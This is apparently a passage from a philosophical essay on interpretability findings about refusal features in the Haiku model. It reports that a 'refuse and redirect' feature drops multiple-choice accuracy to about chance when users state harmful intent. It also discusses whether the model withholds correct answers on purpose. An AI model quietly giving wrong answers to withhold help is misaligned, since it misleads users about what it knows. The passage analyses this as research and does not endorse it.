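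To be evidence of an instruction to refuse, a state should still produce a refusal when something blocks the usual opening. One result from Haiku comes close to meeting this test. Given a prompt that disguised its subject, the model began to answer, then stopped itself in the next sentence with "However, I cannot". Some refusal features instead promoted a direct "I" and worked against "However". When the researchers suppressed the features that promoted "However", the model mostly refused directly. This happened only when they held the attention patterns fixed, and the result changed when attention could respond to the suppression. The harmful-request features had also become active on the model's own words, so the model seems to have refused because it detected the harmful request late, not because it had aimed to refuse throughout.

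### Withholding without refusing

The best candidate for a flexible instruction is a single feature described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which presents its results as preliminary. The feature, called "refuse and redirect", is active when Haiku detects harm in a request and offers something else instead. Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a test with two possible answers per question. When a statement before each question suggested that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent. Reducing the feature's activity raised accuracy to 93 per cent.

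Haiku still represented the right answer. Features for correct answers were more active on it than on the wrong one in about 93 per cent of cases. The error arose in the attention heads that normally carry the correct answer forward. The "refuse and redirect" feature interacted with harm-detecting features, and together they reduced the heads' attention to the text those features marked. When the researchers strengthened a harm-detecting feature on the wrong answer, accuracy rose to 81 per cent because the model now avoided that answer instead.

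The division of labour is unusually explicit, with the harm detectors marking what is harmful and the other feature making the model avoid whatever they mark. Separate vehicles carry the two contents, which later come together in the same attention heads. This also resembles the combination of a fact with a goal that Millikan requires of a purely directive state. The harmful statements didn't affect the pretrained model, so post-training presumably either created this mechanism or extended it to such questions.

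The feature seems to reduce help with harmful requests through different behaviours. In open conversation, Haiku declines the request and suggests an alternative. For example, when a user asked for a fake invoice, it offered a template for a genuine one. On a multiple-choice question, where it cannot suggest an alternative, it may choose the wrong letter. If the feature produces all these behaviours because each one keeps harmful help from the user, it passes Ward's test more convincingly than anything in the Dallas circuit.

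But the multiple-choice results fit that description poorly. Haiku gave users who announced a harmful purpose the right answer 62 times out of 129, or 48.1 per cent, which is close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two options. A model that succeeded in withholding answers would be wrong nearly every time. More likely, the feature weakens attention to anything marked as harmful, whatever the result, and the more sensible alternatives in open conversation come from the rest of the model. If so, the feature has the same effect each time, as a trigger does. A version with five options would help to decide between the two explanations, because guessing would then give 20 per cent and deliberate withholding would still give close to zero.
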